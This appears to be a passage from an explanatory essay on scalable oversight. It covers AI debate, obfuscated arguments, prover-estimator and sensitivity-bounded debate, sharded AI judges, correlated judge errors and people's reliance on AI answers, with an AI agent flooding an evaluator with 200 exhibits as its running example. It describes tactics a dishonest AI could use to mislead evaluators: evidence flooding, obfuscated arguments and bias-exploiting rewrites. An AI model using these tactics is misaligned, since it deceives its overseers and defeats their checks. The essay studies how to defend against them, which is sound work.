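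Wagner offers her reforms to start a discussion. *Comments on Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, a 2011 response, broadly agrees with her about the problem. Wagner's proposal would require judges to decide whether participation was really balanced, which could be difficult if a dominant company supported a token opponent. It also assumes that there are opponents worth keeping, and an evaluation of an AI may have none unless someone appoints them.

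### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Most of these institutions penalise disorder, irrelevance and attempts to shift the burden of sorting onto someone else. An AI agent could avoid all three and still flood the evaluator. If it attached 200 accurate and relevant exhibits under clear headings, she would have little to object to under Rule 34, and the file would get full marks on a precision test. Limits on length, charges for volume and rules against repetition address flooding more directly, but even these would not ensure that the exhibits she checked included the shut-off log.

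Discovery also differs from AI evaluation because the documents go to an opponent, who has every reason to search them for mistakes, and the judge or jury sees only the few that the lawyers present. An AI evaluator working alone has to both search for mistakes and weigh the evidence. Facciola, a retired magistrate judge, recalls in *Let's trash 'data dump' litigation ploys* that lawyers would bring binders full of documents to trial and only a handful ended up in evidence. He says he has never seen a single document decide a case. In a safety report, however, one failed test can be enough to reject a device.

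The opponent in a lawsuit also asks for particular documents. Facciola advises lawyers to request only what they need, since a precise request reduces the risk of a dump. Rule 34 relies on such requests too, because a party can't organise documents to match categories that nobody has named. An AI agent, however, often decides what to attach, so an evaluator who wanted the benefit of the rule would have to specify in advance which tests and records she needed.

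Penalties also work differently for AI agents. A litigant risks its money and reputation, and its lawyers have professional duties and reputations to protect. Judges can make the litigant pay costs, draw conclusions against it or end its case. An AI agent has no assets or professional licence to lose, so a fine would fall on the company that built or deployed it. The fine would change the agent's behaviour only if the company retrained or restricted it in response. Rejecting the report could affect the agent more directly if training took the rejection into account.

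An evaluator can ask an AI to do more work organizing its evidence than a court can ask of a litigant. Acciona avoided having to redo its production of nearly four million documents partly because the district had not shown that the work would be proportionate. An AI agent could relabel 200 exhibits, remove the duplicates and identify the decisive test in minutes. The evaluator would still have to check the labels, and unlike a judge, she might have no opposing lawyer to point out errors.

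## Can a debating opponent expose the flaw?

A company that receives a large volume of documents from its opponent in a lawsuit has lawyers who want to find the damaging email. In AI debate, a rival AI would give an evaluator similar help by pointing her to a mistake in the submission. She would then read only the disputed part, so the submission's length should no longer matter.

### Following one line of argument

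In the medical-device case, an opponent that knew about the faulty shut-off log could defeat the flood almost immediately by telling the evaluator that the log came from an earlier version of the software. If the agent replied that both versions handle the shut-off identically, the opponent would point to a line of code that had changed. The evaluator would then compare the two versions of that line, and the agent could not change the result by citing its other 199 exhibits or adding 10,000 more.

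Irving and colleagues picture the full reason for an answer as a tree of all the points and counterpoints on the question, which may be far too large for a person to read. A debate follows only one path through the tree. If both debaters are skilled, each steers towards the weakest point in the other's argument, so a claim that survives is probably sound on the branches they didn't explore. Similarly, an amateur Go player who can't assess a professional's moves can watch two professionals play and see who wins.

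Counting prime numbers shows how quickly a debate can narrow to a single number. Suppose a debater states how many primes are below about a billion, and how many fall in the lower half of that range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong. The opponent picks a half with a wrong count, the debater splits it again, and after about 30 splits they are arguing about one number. The judge has to do some addition and check whether that number is prime.

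Irving and colleagues also want the judge to treat one exposed flaw as enough to win, however many other arguments the opponent leaves unanswered. Under this rule, each extra weak argument gives the opponent another target, so a Gish gallop becomes a liability. But they expect some judges to find the rule unnatural. A judge who sees a debater's minor point refuted may still believe its more emotional one. The rule also works badly when a conclusion rests on many pieces of weak evidence, because the conclusion can still be right if one piece is wrong. For such cases, they suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it.

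The one experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" compared evidence that opponents choose with evidence picked at random. The judge was a small image-recognition program that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With random pixels, it identified 59.4% of digits correctly. In the debate version, a liar committed to a false answer, then took turns with an honest debater to reveal pixels. The honest debater won on 88.9% of the images, even though an image counted as a loss if any of the nine possible lies succeeded. When the liar did not have to commit in advance, the honest debater won on 74.4%. The results suggest that an opponent can make a judge much more accurate when it can check only a little evidence, but both debaters could see the entire digit and neither could misreport a pixel.

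The 2024 post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes doubly-efficient debate, a version of debate for longer tasks. One AI writes out every step of its work, the other points to a step it considers wrong, and the judge reads only that step. The judge's effort stays the same however long the record is, and the honest AI needs only slightly more computation than the task requires. This nearly solves ordinary flooding, provided the opponent can find the faulty step and the judge can recognise it.

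The drawback is that the AI must write out every step in a form a person could judge. A model may answer a question quickly using patterns from its training data, while a justification that people could follow might be as long as the training data. Debaters could avoid writing all of it by expanding only the part in dispute, as in the prime-counting example. But the opponent then has to know which part is wrong before anyone has written out the details.

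### When neither debater can find the flaw

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates in which the debaters and the judge were all people. According to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), they debated simple but counterintuitive physics questions, largely from the book *Thinking Physics*. Barnes and Christiano chose judges who reasoned carefully but got at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debate questions would be hard for them.

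Dishonest debaters used several tricks, and the researchers found remedies for most of them. Debaters dodged questions, so the researchers made both sides state definite claims and pursue one objection at a time. Debaters also made ambiguous statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them, so the researchers added cross-examination. If the debater is an AI, its opponent could question a copy saved when the statement was made, which would have no record of the later debate.

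"Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem" reports no remedy for obfuscated arguments, in which neither debater can locate the few faulty steps. These arguments have so many steps that a random search is unlikely to find the faulty ones, so the honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Quick tests can show whether a number is prime, but no known method can find the prime factors of a number like this in a reasonable time. When asked whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors smaller than itself, the honest debater says yes. It explains that a test shows the number is not prime and offers a proof that the test is reliable.

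The dishonest debater says no and splits its case into two claims: there is no factor below some number X, and there is none above it. It chooses X so that, as far as either debater can tell, the two claims are equally likely to be false. The honest debater knows that at least one is false but can't tell which. If it could always tell, it could keep dividing the range until it found a factor, which is the problem that nobody knows how to solve. Prime counting used the same kind of splitting, but there the opponent knew which half to choose.

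Like the honest debater, the dishonest debater can claim that a step in its opponent's proof must be wrong without being able to say which one. A judge who checks a step from either debater's proof will almost certainly find it correct.

Barnes and Christiano call this example simplistic and don't think it would defeat debate in practice, because the two arguments look so different. The honest debater could explain that checking the proof is much easier than finding factors. Failing to find a mistake in the proof is therefore good evidence that it has none, whereas failing to find a factor is little evidence that none exists.

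The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. Barnes and Christiano believe they could construct obfuscated arguments that look like honest ones for every physics question they studied. In their examples, which include problems about an iceberg and a ball on a string, they saw no easy way to find the flaw without checking every step.

### Why honest arguments look the same

A judge can't identify an obfuscated argument by its length, because an honest explanation for a layperson can be just as long. Barnes and Christiano sketched two honest arguments about physics, and each had about 30 steps with less than half of the argument written out. An expert may also know the answer from experience and have to build a separate argument for someone without that experience. A judge therefore can't dismiss an argument just because it differs from the reasoning that led the debater to the answer.

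Small doubts about the steps can add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, all of them necessary, and each is 99% likely to be right. If errors are independent, the chance that every step is right is

0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37, or 37%.

The opponent can reasonably think the argument probably fails, yet any step it picks will probably be right. If errors tend to occur together, the chance that every step is right is higher, up to 99%, but the judge may not know whether errors follow this pattern.

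An honest debater whose argument has 100 necessary and independent steps would need to be about 99.9% certain of each step to be 90% confident in the conclusion. In their honest examples, Barnes and Christiano found that the judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a single step before favouring the honest side, and they thought this was probably too much to ask.

Checking more steps raises a judge's confidence slowly. Suppose she starts at even odds between an argument with no flaw and one with a single flaw among its 100 steps. If she checks 50 steps at random and finds no flaw, the odds that the argument is sound rise to 2 to 1. She would have to check 90 steps without finding a flaw to reach 10 to 1.

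In an ordinary flood, the judge lacks only the time to find the flaw, so the flood would fail if someone could show her where to look. With an obfuscated argument, the opponent doesn't know where the flaw is either. If the agent in the device example offered a long chain of calculations with an error that no available expert could locate, a hired opponent would be no better than the evaluator at choosing which five steps to check.

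The honest debater could argue that the opponent's whole argument looks suspicious. In the discussion below their post, Barnes and Christiano agree that this is the obvious next step, but they worry that the reasons may be hard to convey. For example, a physicist may sense from long practice that an approach makes a problem needlessly messy, but that judgement is hard to prove to a layperson in a debate. One reader suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments first and then quote from each other's. The researchers replied that this works only if the arguments are short enough to write out.

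*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores another defence, in which the opponent gives the submitter a similar problem whose answer the opponent already knows. For RSA-2048, the opponent could choose two large primes, multiply them, and ask the submitter which part of the range contains a factor of the product. A submitter that couldn't answer would have no good basis for its claims about RSA-2048 either. The post reports that this approach works in some examples and fails in others.

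The physics debates show that people can produce obfuscated arguments, but not how often an AI would. Barnes and Christiano had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. They note that the tactic's value was less clear in free-form debates, where a dishonest debater has many simpler ways to cause confusion.

They conclude that a judge can trust a large argument only if a random search would be likely to expose a false one. That is possible if the argument is short, or if it is robust, meaning only many errors could make its conclusion false. Later researchers built their debate rules around robustness.

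### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, present a method, first released in 2025, that does not require the opponent to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, gives an answer and defends it. The other, the estimator, says how likely each part of the defence is to be true. A debate proceeds as follows:

1. The prover divides its claim into a few subclaims.
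2. The estimator assigns probabilities to them.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. The prover divides that subclaim in the same way, and the process repeats until a person can judge what remains.

The prover earns points by correctly identifying the estimator's errors. After each split, the rules compare the estimator's earlier probability for a claim with the one implied by its new probabilities for the subclaims. In the last round, the rules compare its probability with the human judgement. An estimator that gives unreasonable probabilities will eventually contradict itself or the human judgement.

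In an obfuscated argument with one false subclaim among 100, the estimator can give each subclaim a 1% chance of being false. The prover can't identify the false one either, so it will probably pick a true one, and the estimator's probability for that subclaim is off by only one percentage point. If the same thing happens after the next split, the error shrinks to 0.01 percentage points. The prover therefore gains almost nothing from its argument, even though the estimator never finds the flaw.

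Code review works similarly. A reviewer who can't find a bug in a large program can still doubt the parts where bugs are likely, and the programmer then has to supply enough tests to overcome those doubts. If the code had a fault that neither side could locate, the programmer would struggle to show that any particular doubt was unreasonable.

The difficulty is that an honest prover with 100 necessary steps could face the same doubts. It knows that every step is true, but showing that a particular one is true corrects the estimator by only one point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success only for honest arguments that are stable. An argument is ρ-stable (ρ is the Greek letter rho) if, for any small probability ε,

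a chance of at most ε that each subclaim's answer is wrong → a chance of at most ρ × ε that the conclusion is wrong.

This must hold however the errors are related. If a conclusion needs all 100 steps, ρ is 100. A 1% doubt about each step could mean that exactly one step is always wrong, so the conclusion always fails. Now suppose a conclusion needs most studies of a drug to support it, and two thirds do. Then ρ is 4, so a 1% doubt about each study creates at most a 4% doubt about the conclusion.

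Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two main results. First, an honest prover can win against any estimator if it has a stable argument and knows the answer to every subclaim. Second, an honest estimator can do well on average against a dishonest prover, even if the prover's argument is unstable and obfuscated. The method can therefore reject a true claim when the argument for it is unstable, but it still protects against false claims.

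These guarantees apply only on average over many questions, so the judge could still be wrong about a particular one. The estimator's winning strategy can also depend on the prover's, so developers would have to keep retraining the estimator as the prover changed. The upper limit on the computation the estimator needs includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is about 33,000 for five subclaims and over a billion for ten, so the efficiency result is useful only for small splits. The proof shows that a fairly efficient strategy exists, but it constructs that strategy using the correct answers, which nobody would have in practice, so developers would still have to find one through training.

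The original version also contained an error in its main theorem. That version defined stability using conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that one subclaim is true given the answers to others. The July 2026 version uses each subclaim's overall probability instead. Chen, Li and Xun, who found and fixed the error, also worked with Brown-Cohen on a simpler method.

### Rejecting arguments that are too sensitive

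*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules under which the opponent needs to understand only how an argument fits together. The submitter divides its claim into subclaims and says which are true. The opponent then either shows that a few errors could too easily overturn the conclusion, in which case the submitter loses, or picks a subclaim at random to examine further.

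Their main example is a research agent that defends a statistical assumption by citing the literature. Everyone agrees to accept the assumption if a majority of the papers on the subject are correct and support it. Suppose the agent says that two thirds of them do. If the assumption actually lacks majority support, at least one sixth of all the papers must be among those the agent has misdescribed, because two thirds minus one half is one sixth. The opponent picks at random from the two thirds, so its chance of finding a misdescribed paper is at least

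(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4.

Now suppose there are 99 papers and the agent says that exactly 50 support the assumption. One false report among the 50 could hide that only 49 do. The opponent would have to check all 50 papers to be sure of finding that report. Under the new rules, it can instead point out that the conclusion depends on every one of the 50, and the agent loses.

The table shows how the chance of catching a lie changes as the agent claims more support, assuming that the agent lies about as few papers as possible.

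| Papers said to support the claim, out of 99 | Fewest false reports if the claim is wrong | Chance that one check finds a false report | Chance that five checks find one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 10% |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 45% |
| 60 | 11 | 18% | 65% |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 79% |
| 75 | 26 | 35% | 89% |

In the earlier spot-check formula, adding accurate exhibits made a single bad one harder to find. Here, a dishonest agent must make more false reports to claim a comfortable majority, which makes its lie easier to detect.

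Li and colleagues extend this idea to any agreed rule for combining subclaims, using fractional block sensitivity. Each subclaim gets a weight of zero or more, such that any set of subclaims whose errors would together overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least one. The sensitivity, ρ, is the smallest total weight that all the subclaims can have under this condition. This is the same ρ as in prover-estimator debate.

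If the agent says that 66 of 99 papers support the claim, 17 errors would overturn the conclusion, so each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17 and ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. If the agent says that 50 papers support the claim, one error would overturn the conclusion, so each of the 50 gets a weight of 1 and ρ is 50.

The opponent can also use the weights to sample subclaims, picking each with probability equal to its weight divided by ρ. If the conclusion is false, the weights of the false subclaims must sum to at least one, so the opponent has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one. The opponent doesn't need to know which subclaims are false, so obfuscating the argument gives the submitter no special advantage.

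### The number of judgements needed

If a paper is too complicated for a person to judge directly, the submitter may have to divide the claim about it into further subclaims. Suppose each claim has q subclaims and the debate goes through d levels of splitting before reaching questions that a person can answer. Checking everything would take qᵈ judgements, but one run of the debate follows a single path and needs only one. If the sensitivity is at most ρ at every split, a run exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ.

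With 99 subclaims per split, a sensitivity of 4 and three levels, checking everything would take 99³ = 970,299 judgements. A single run would have at least a 1 in 64 (4³) chance of exposing a false claim. To raise that chance to 95%, the judge would need about 190 runs, each with a new random path.

Li and colleagues also prove that no method of the same general kind can do much better. If the sensitivity is at least ρ at every split, the number of judgements any reliable method needs grows at least in proportion to ρᵈ (written Ω(ρᵈ)). In the example, a judge would need at least 58 judgements under any such method to be right 95% of the time. The bound holds even if the opponent is honest and can see the entire tree.

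The lower bound depends on two assumptions. The first is that human judgement is a black box, meaning that a method can use a person's answers to questions but not information about how the person reaches them. Computer scientists know of stronger methods for when they can inspect the code that produces the answers, but Li and colleagues doubt that anyone could apply these to human judgement. The second assumption is that the final questions are all different. If 99 subclaims all rested on the same study, one judgement about that study would settle them.

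The new rules give stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate. They protect the judge on each question, and honesty is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable. But both methods cover the same class of problems, and both offer large efficiency gains only when the argument is robust.

### What honest but fragile arguments lose

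Some true conclusions depend on every step of the argument. A single invalid step can ruin a mathematical proof, and a device may be safe only if all 200 of its components work. A limit on sensitivity applies to honest submitters too, so an agent with a correct but unstable argument loses the debate unless it can find a more stable one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this loss because their method can't distinguish a true but unstable argument from a false one.

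Rearranging a fragile argument doesn't make its flaw easier to find. Suppose the limit on ρ is 4 and the agent claims that all 200 components work. A single list has a sensitivity of 200, so the agent would lose. It could instead divide the components into four groups, divide each group into four again, and continue for four levels, which has room for 4⁴ = 256 components. Every split would then be within the limit, but the guaranteed chance of exposing one faulty component would fall to 1/256, slightly worse than the 1/200 chance of finding it by picking a component at random.

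Real redundancy helps. If a claim rests on 15 separate tests, and any eight valid ones would establish it, the agent must misreport at least eight to defend a false claim. One random check would then have a better than even chance of finding a false report. If the agent ran all 15 on the wrong version of the software, any log the evaluator opened would contain the mistake. But all 200 components would still need to work, even if the tests on each were repeated.

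How much this matters depends on the kind of work under review. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that important problems will mostly fall into two groups. Computers could check the exact mathematical parts using formal proof languages such as Lean, and debate could handle claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. Barnes and Christiano were less optimistic in 2020, when they wrote that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are small or robust enough.

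### Judges who make mistakes

The guarantees are mathematical theorems, and neither paper tests its rules with human judges or trained AI debaters. Both assume that the human judge answers the final question in a debate correctly, which can be hard even when that question is narrow. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute about one line in a proof thousands of pages long. The debaters could continue until the judge had to check only a simple logical inference, but the inference might still involve concepts she had never heard of.

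Small errors by the judge could also make it hard to tell true claims from false ones. In the example with three levels and a sensitivity of 4, a false claim is guaranteed to lose at least one run in 64, or about 1.6% of runs. If the judge wrongly rejected 2% of correct final answers, an honest submitter would lose 2% of its runs. The judge could then no longer reject a claim just because it lost once in 190 runs. She would have to compare how often true and false claims lose, which could take many more runs. An honest submitter that accidentally misdescribed a few papers would create a similar problem, because the guarantee for honest submitters assumes that they answer every subclaim correctly.

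How a debater presents its case can also affect people's verdicts. Liu and colleagues had 369 people each judge one AI debate about a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a particular bias, without changing the facts of the story. One kind of rewrite made the argument longer and added another supporting reason. The other three used jargon, logical fallacies or an early claim meant to anchor the judge's view. Across all four kinds, verdicts moved towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (plausible range 2.9 to 14.2). Longer arguments had the largest estimated effect, at 11.1 points, but no single kind had a statistically significant effect.

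The experiment probably exaggerates how well such tactics would work in a real debate. Liu and colleagues kept only rewrites that had moved at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction. They also left the opposing side's text unchanged, so the opponent could not respond to the rewritten argument. The result raises more doubt about the assumption that the judge's answer is correct, because participants' verdicts shifted with the presentation even though they had only a six-turn debate to read and could earn a small bonus for choosing the real culprit.

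## Does dividing the reading among AI judges and assistants help?

An evaluator could have AI models read the whole file instead of relying on an opponent to point out the flaw. Lawyers already use software to sort millions of documents, and machine reading is now cheap. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, used Jev, a model that picks from fixed answers and writes no explanation, to make about 5,000 judgements for roughly six cents. At Jev's list price, reading 200 exhibits of 2,000 tokens each would cost less than two cents. If a model carefully examined every exhibit, the evaluator would no longer be limited to a one-in-forty chance of finding the bad shut-off log, but a model given the whole file may not check all of it.

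### Giving each judge fewer decisions

In *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation* (2026), Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University tested whether AI judges do better with fewer decisions to make. They gave a judge model a piece of work and a list of criteria, and asked which criteria the work met. In the divided version, which they call sharding, separate requests to the same model each included all the work but only some of the criteria.

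Several calls can use more computation than one, which might explain any improvement. The researchers therefore added a comparison in which a single call was meant to have the combined budget of all the separate ones. Suppose 100 criteria are split evenly among 25 calls, each limited to 1,500 output tokens. The calls have 37,500 tokens in total, or 375 per criterion. A single call with the same 37,500 tokens differs only in making 100 decisions instead of four.

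To measure agreement with human experts, the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and a kappa of 1 means agreement is perfect. If chance would produce agreement on half the criteria, a judge that agrees with the experts on 80% of them has a kappa of 0.6, and one that agrees on 90% has a kappa of 0.8.

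The main test used an attempt to replicate an AI research paper. Experts had graded the attempt on 116 criteria. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, agreement with the experts (kappa) was 0.604 for a single call, 0.598 for a single call with the full budget, and 0.789 when the researchers divided the criteria.

The budgets were less equal in this test than the design suggests. According to the paper's appendix, the full-budget call could write at most 8,000 tokens, or about 69 per criterion, while each separate call could write up to 1,500. The full-budget call also had to describe its check of every criterion, so it may have run short of space. A larger budget did help two of the three other models that judged the same submission:

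| Judge model | Kappa, single call | Kappa, single call with larger budget | Kappa, divided criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

For Opus 4.6, the larger budget closed more than half of the gap between the single call and the divided version. Dividing the reading still gave the best result for all three models.

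In one comparison with Sonnet 4.6, dividing the criteria into groups of 32 worked best, with a kappa of 0.86, against 0.73 for one criterion per call and 0.70 for all of them together. The groups also used about one twenty-third as many input tokens as one criterion per call, because the model has to reread the work on every call.

For short lists of criteria, a checklist may work as well as dividing the work. The researchers had a single judge fill in a table with a supporting quotation and a verdict for each criterion. This matched division on legal work with a moderate number of criteria. On the replication attempt, with Opus 4.8 as the judge, division's lead over the checklist grew from 0.02 at 16 criteria to 0.17 at 116.

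Division helped less on legal work overall. The judge read a full contract, typically about 34,000 tokens long, and graded work that lawyers had already assessed. Across 13 tasks, agreement with the lawyers (kappa) was 0.612 for a single call, 0.628 for a single call with the full budget, and 0.655 when the criteria were divided into groups of four. Division's advantage over the full-budget call was only 0.027, with a plausible range of 0.002 to 0.052. In clinical trial assessments of 22 questions each, division helped Haiku 4.5 but not the stronger models.

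Dividing the reading did not help when the judge could settle each question by reading a piece of code directly. A single call could review 64 code changes without losing accuracy, and dividing them left the results the same or slightly worse. Division therefore seems to help only when a judge has too many difficult decisions to handle at once.

In a separate audit, overloaded judges reported leaving 73% to 84% of their decisions unchecked. They tended to reject criteria by default, including many that the work had met. But they accepted unmet criteria more often when the presentation they saw had been selected from several presentations of the same work. Dividing the decisions reduced this effect.

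### More decisions or more evidence

The experiment varied the number of criteria judged per call, but every call included all the evidence. Evidence flooding increases the amount of evidence, so any conclusion about it from this experiment is an inference.

Akinwande and colleagues summarise their explanation in a simple model:

chance of catching a failure = chance that the evidence could reveal it × effect of the budget per decision × effect of the number of decisions.

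In a controlled test with multiplication problems, the last two factors explained about 91% of the variation in the judge's agreement with the correct answers. The model has no separate factor for the amount of evidence, because the researchers kept the evidence fixed in their comparisons.

Suppose an AI judge has to use all 200 exhibits to decide whether the medical device meets 50 safety requirements. If it overlooks the faulty log because it has 49 other requirements to assess, giving the shut-off requirement to a separate judge should help, since that judge could search the whole file for anything about the shut-off. But if the first judge overlooks the log because it can't read 200 exhibits carefully, the second judge has the same problem.

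### Splitting up the file

The evaluator could instead give each assistant 20 exhibits and have another model combine their reports. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, identify three sources of error in this approach. Splitting the text can separate facts that make sense only together, an assistant can misread its part, and the combining model can make mistakes even if every report is right. The losses compound, so if each source of error leaves 90% of the possible score, the whole system achieves about 73%.

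Splitting can still be worthwhile, because models make more mistakes as a text gets longer. In experiments with 2024 models, Xu and colleagues found that weaker models reading short parts often did better than a stronger model reading everything. With newer models, splitting may not be necessary until the text is much longer. But better assistants still cannot find a connection that none of them could see from its own part, a problem the researchers call the "Silo Effect".

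The medical-device file could contain such a connection. One exhibit shows that the shut-off test used version 2.0 of the software, and another shows that the device ships with version 2.1. Both exhibits are accurate. If the evaluator divides the 200 exhibits randomly into batches of 20 for ten assistants, the chance that one assistant receives both is 19/199, or about 10%. To ensure that every pair appears together in some batch, she would have to put each exhibit in at least 11 batches, because there are 199 other exhibits and each batch has room for only 19 of them. With 200 exhibits, that requires at least 110 batches.

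Overlapping the parts solves only some of this problem. *LLMs for LLMs* (2025), which describes a way to prompt models about long legal documents, notes that these documents often contain references between sections. Its method adds parts that overlap neighbouring ones, to keep together passages that would otherwise be cut in two. But the overlap doesn't bring together a clause on page 3 and its exception on page 300.

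A better instruction may help more. Xu and colleagues give the example of finding the second-smallest number in a long list. The combining model can find it if each assistant reports the two smallest numbers in its part of the list, but may not receive it if each reports only the second-smallest. Similarly, an evaluator could have every assistant record the software version used in each test, so that the mismatch would show up when she combined the reports. But she would have to know beforehand that the version mattered.

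### Complete information that is hard to use

Even an assistant with all the relevant facts may fail to work out what they imply. In *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (Ning, 2026), an AI buyer chose between two simulated subscriptions, or neither. The sellers disclosed all their terms, but the buyer had to combine them. For example, suppose a 12-month contract has these terms:

- a $6 opening fee;
- a monthly charge of $14;
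- 50 cents for each unit above an allowance of 15 per month;
- a $2 monthly credit for anyone who uses at least 20 units.

A customer who uses 27 units a month pays 6 + 12 × (14 + 0.50 × 12 − 2) = $222.

Sellers could state these rules directly, put them in a different order, or use quantities that the buyer had to convert. Ning kept the word counts the same, so the experiment tested difficulty rather than volume. The buyer was Qwen3-8B, a small, openly available model, and Ning limited how many tokens it could use for reasoning. The table shows how often the buyer made the best choice in the same 12 scenarios.

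| Help given to the buyer | Reasoning limit | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 256 tokens | 30% |
| None | 1,024 tokens | 50% |
| None | 8,192 tokens | 87% |
| Calculator and automatic comparison | 256 tokens | 82% |
| Verified total prices | 256 tokens | 61% |

Under the tightest limit, the unaided buyer did about as well as guessing among the three options. More reasoning and a calculator both helped, but the calculator could only evaluate the formulas the model wrote. In one case the formulas were incomplete and gave totals of 129 and 162 instead of the correct 166.8 and 288, and the buyer then chose the worse subscription.

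Ning also calculated how sellers might set prices and wording if they took the buyer's mistakes into account. In the outcome worst for the buyer, the model with 8,192 tokens lost about 4 units of simulated money on average, although it had the highest accuracy in the table. The buyer with verified totals gained about 33 units. An assistant's accuracy on ordinary files may therefore overstate how well it would do against a submitter that has adapted to its mistakes. With one small model and 12 artificial scenarios, this is only an illustration.

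### Persuading each judge separately

Dividing the decisions gives each claim more attention, but a judge can examine a claim closely and still be misled. For example, a judge that prefers longer answers may still prefer them when it has only one criterion to consider.

Akinwande and colleagues tested persuasion on the legal tasks. With a single Opus 4.8 judge, adding one-sided arguments that the criteria were met raised the share of unmet criteria it accepted from 33% to 51%. Dividing the reading among judges reduced the share to 40%, still well above the 26% they accepted without the arguments. Adding an AI opponent that argued against each claim reduced it to 16%.

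The opponent's objections also led judges to reject good work. In a harder version of the test, judges with an opponent wrongly rejected 24% to 31% of the criteria the work had met. The persuasion tests used only 13 legal tasks, so these effects could be larger or smaller on other tasks.

### Assistants that make the same mistakes

Adding assistants helps most when they make different mistakes. Suppose each of five assistants overlooks the shut-off fault 20% of the time. The chance that all five overlook it is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, if their mistakes are independent, but it is still 20% if they all overlook it in the same cases.

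AI judges share many mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch compared Jev with three fast, inexpensive language models on work that people had already graded, including essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies. On Jev's most confident errors, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated its answer, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. For Perplexity's Decider, another model of the same kind as Jev, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. More expensive models from the language models' developers also repeated the errors.

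Some of these shared errors may be disagreements about how strictly to grade. On most of the panels that used rating scales, the language models and Jev gave lower marks than the human raters, perhaps because of grading conventions nobody had told them about. Second opinions did little to improve accuracy. In the researchers' calculations, passing Jev's uncertain verdicts to one of the fast language models beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even with the most favourable cut-off.

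Rao and Callison-Burch also cite a 2025 comparison of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues, in which larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. None of this directly tests whether an assistant shares the errors of the AI that submitted the work, but the worry is reasonable. If both models assume that a minor software update can't affect an emergency shut-off, the submitter will treat the old test as valid and the assistant won't flag it.

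### People who rely on an AI's answer

A human evaluator who delegates the reading to an AI still has to decide whether to believe the result. Recchia and colleagues studied this decision in two experiments where participants knew the AI was usually right but sometimes wrong.

In the first, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They could question GPT-3.5, and spent about seven minutes on each question. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the answer the model gave when the researchers asked it directly.

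Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they did better on the questions the model had got wrong. In 72 conversations, people reached the right answer even though the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of these, they had drawn out contradictions, pieced together the answer from several replies, or both. The researchers warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that was consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

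The second experiment allowed much more checking. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each on similar subjects. For each one, they read an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, then did about 20 minutes of online research without other AI tools. Half the freelancers also received a list of AI-written questions to guide their research. Those with the list scored 73% on average, and those without it scored 74%. Experts judged only about 40% of the suggested questions likely to be useful, so better guidance might have helped.

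Doing this research made participants more confident in the AI's wrong answers, even though they earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect that finding support for any claim in the answer made people more confident in its conclusion. An evaluator could make the same mistake after her assistants confirm 199 accurate exhibits. Ten people who did the research without any AI answer averaged 73%, and two of them scored higher than all 106 main participants, but ten people are too few for a firm comparison.

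Recchia and colleagues also offer a less optimistic reading of the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people did better with an unreliable assistant than on their own. On the exam questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the assistant were less likely to be right. Participants overall may have gained partly by answering the questions they knew and accepting the assistant's answers to the rest. That would not help an evaluator who knows less than the AI about everything in the file. However, Recchia and colleagues' own study used older models and short answers, so its results don't show how well people would work with current assistants on a large file.

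### When writing is as cheap as reading

The same technology that makes a file cheaper to read also makes it cheaper to produce. The share of a file that an evaluator can afford to have read, up to a maximum of 100%, is

(evaluator's spending / submitter's spending) × (cost of producing an exhibit / cost of reading one).

Suppose a submitter and an evaluator spend the same amount, and an exhibit costs $50 to produce and $10 for a person to read. The evaluator can afford to read everything. If AI cuts the cost of production to five cents, she can afford to read only 0.5% of the exhibits. If AI assistants then cut the cost of reading to one cent, the original balance is restored and she can again afford to read everything. But the submitter can still get ahead by spending more or by copying existing documents at almost no cost.

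Dividing the decisions among judges increases the total amount of reading, because each judge reads the whole file. The cost measure in Ning's experiment counted an input token as one tenth of an output token, so ten judges reading the whole file would count as much as writing it once.

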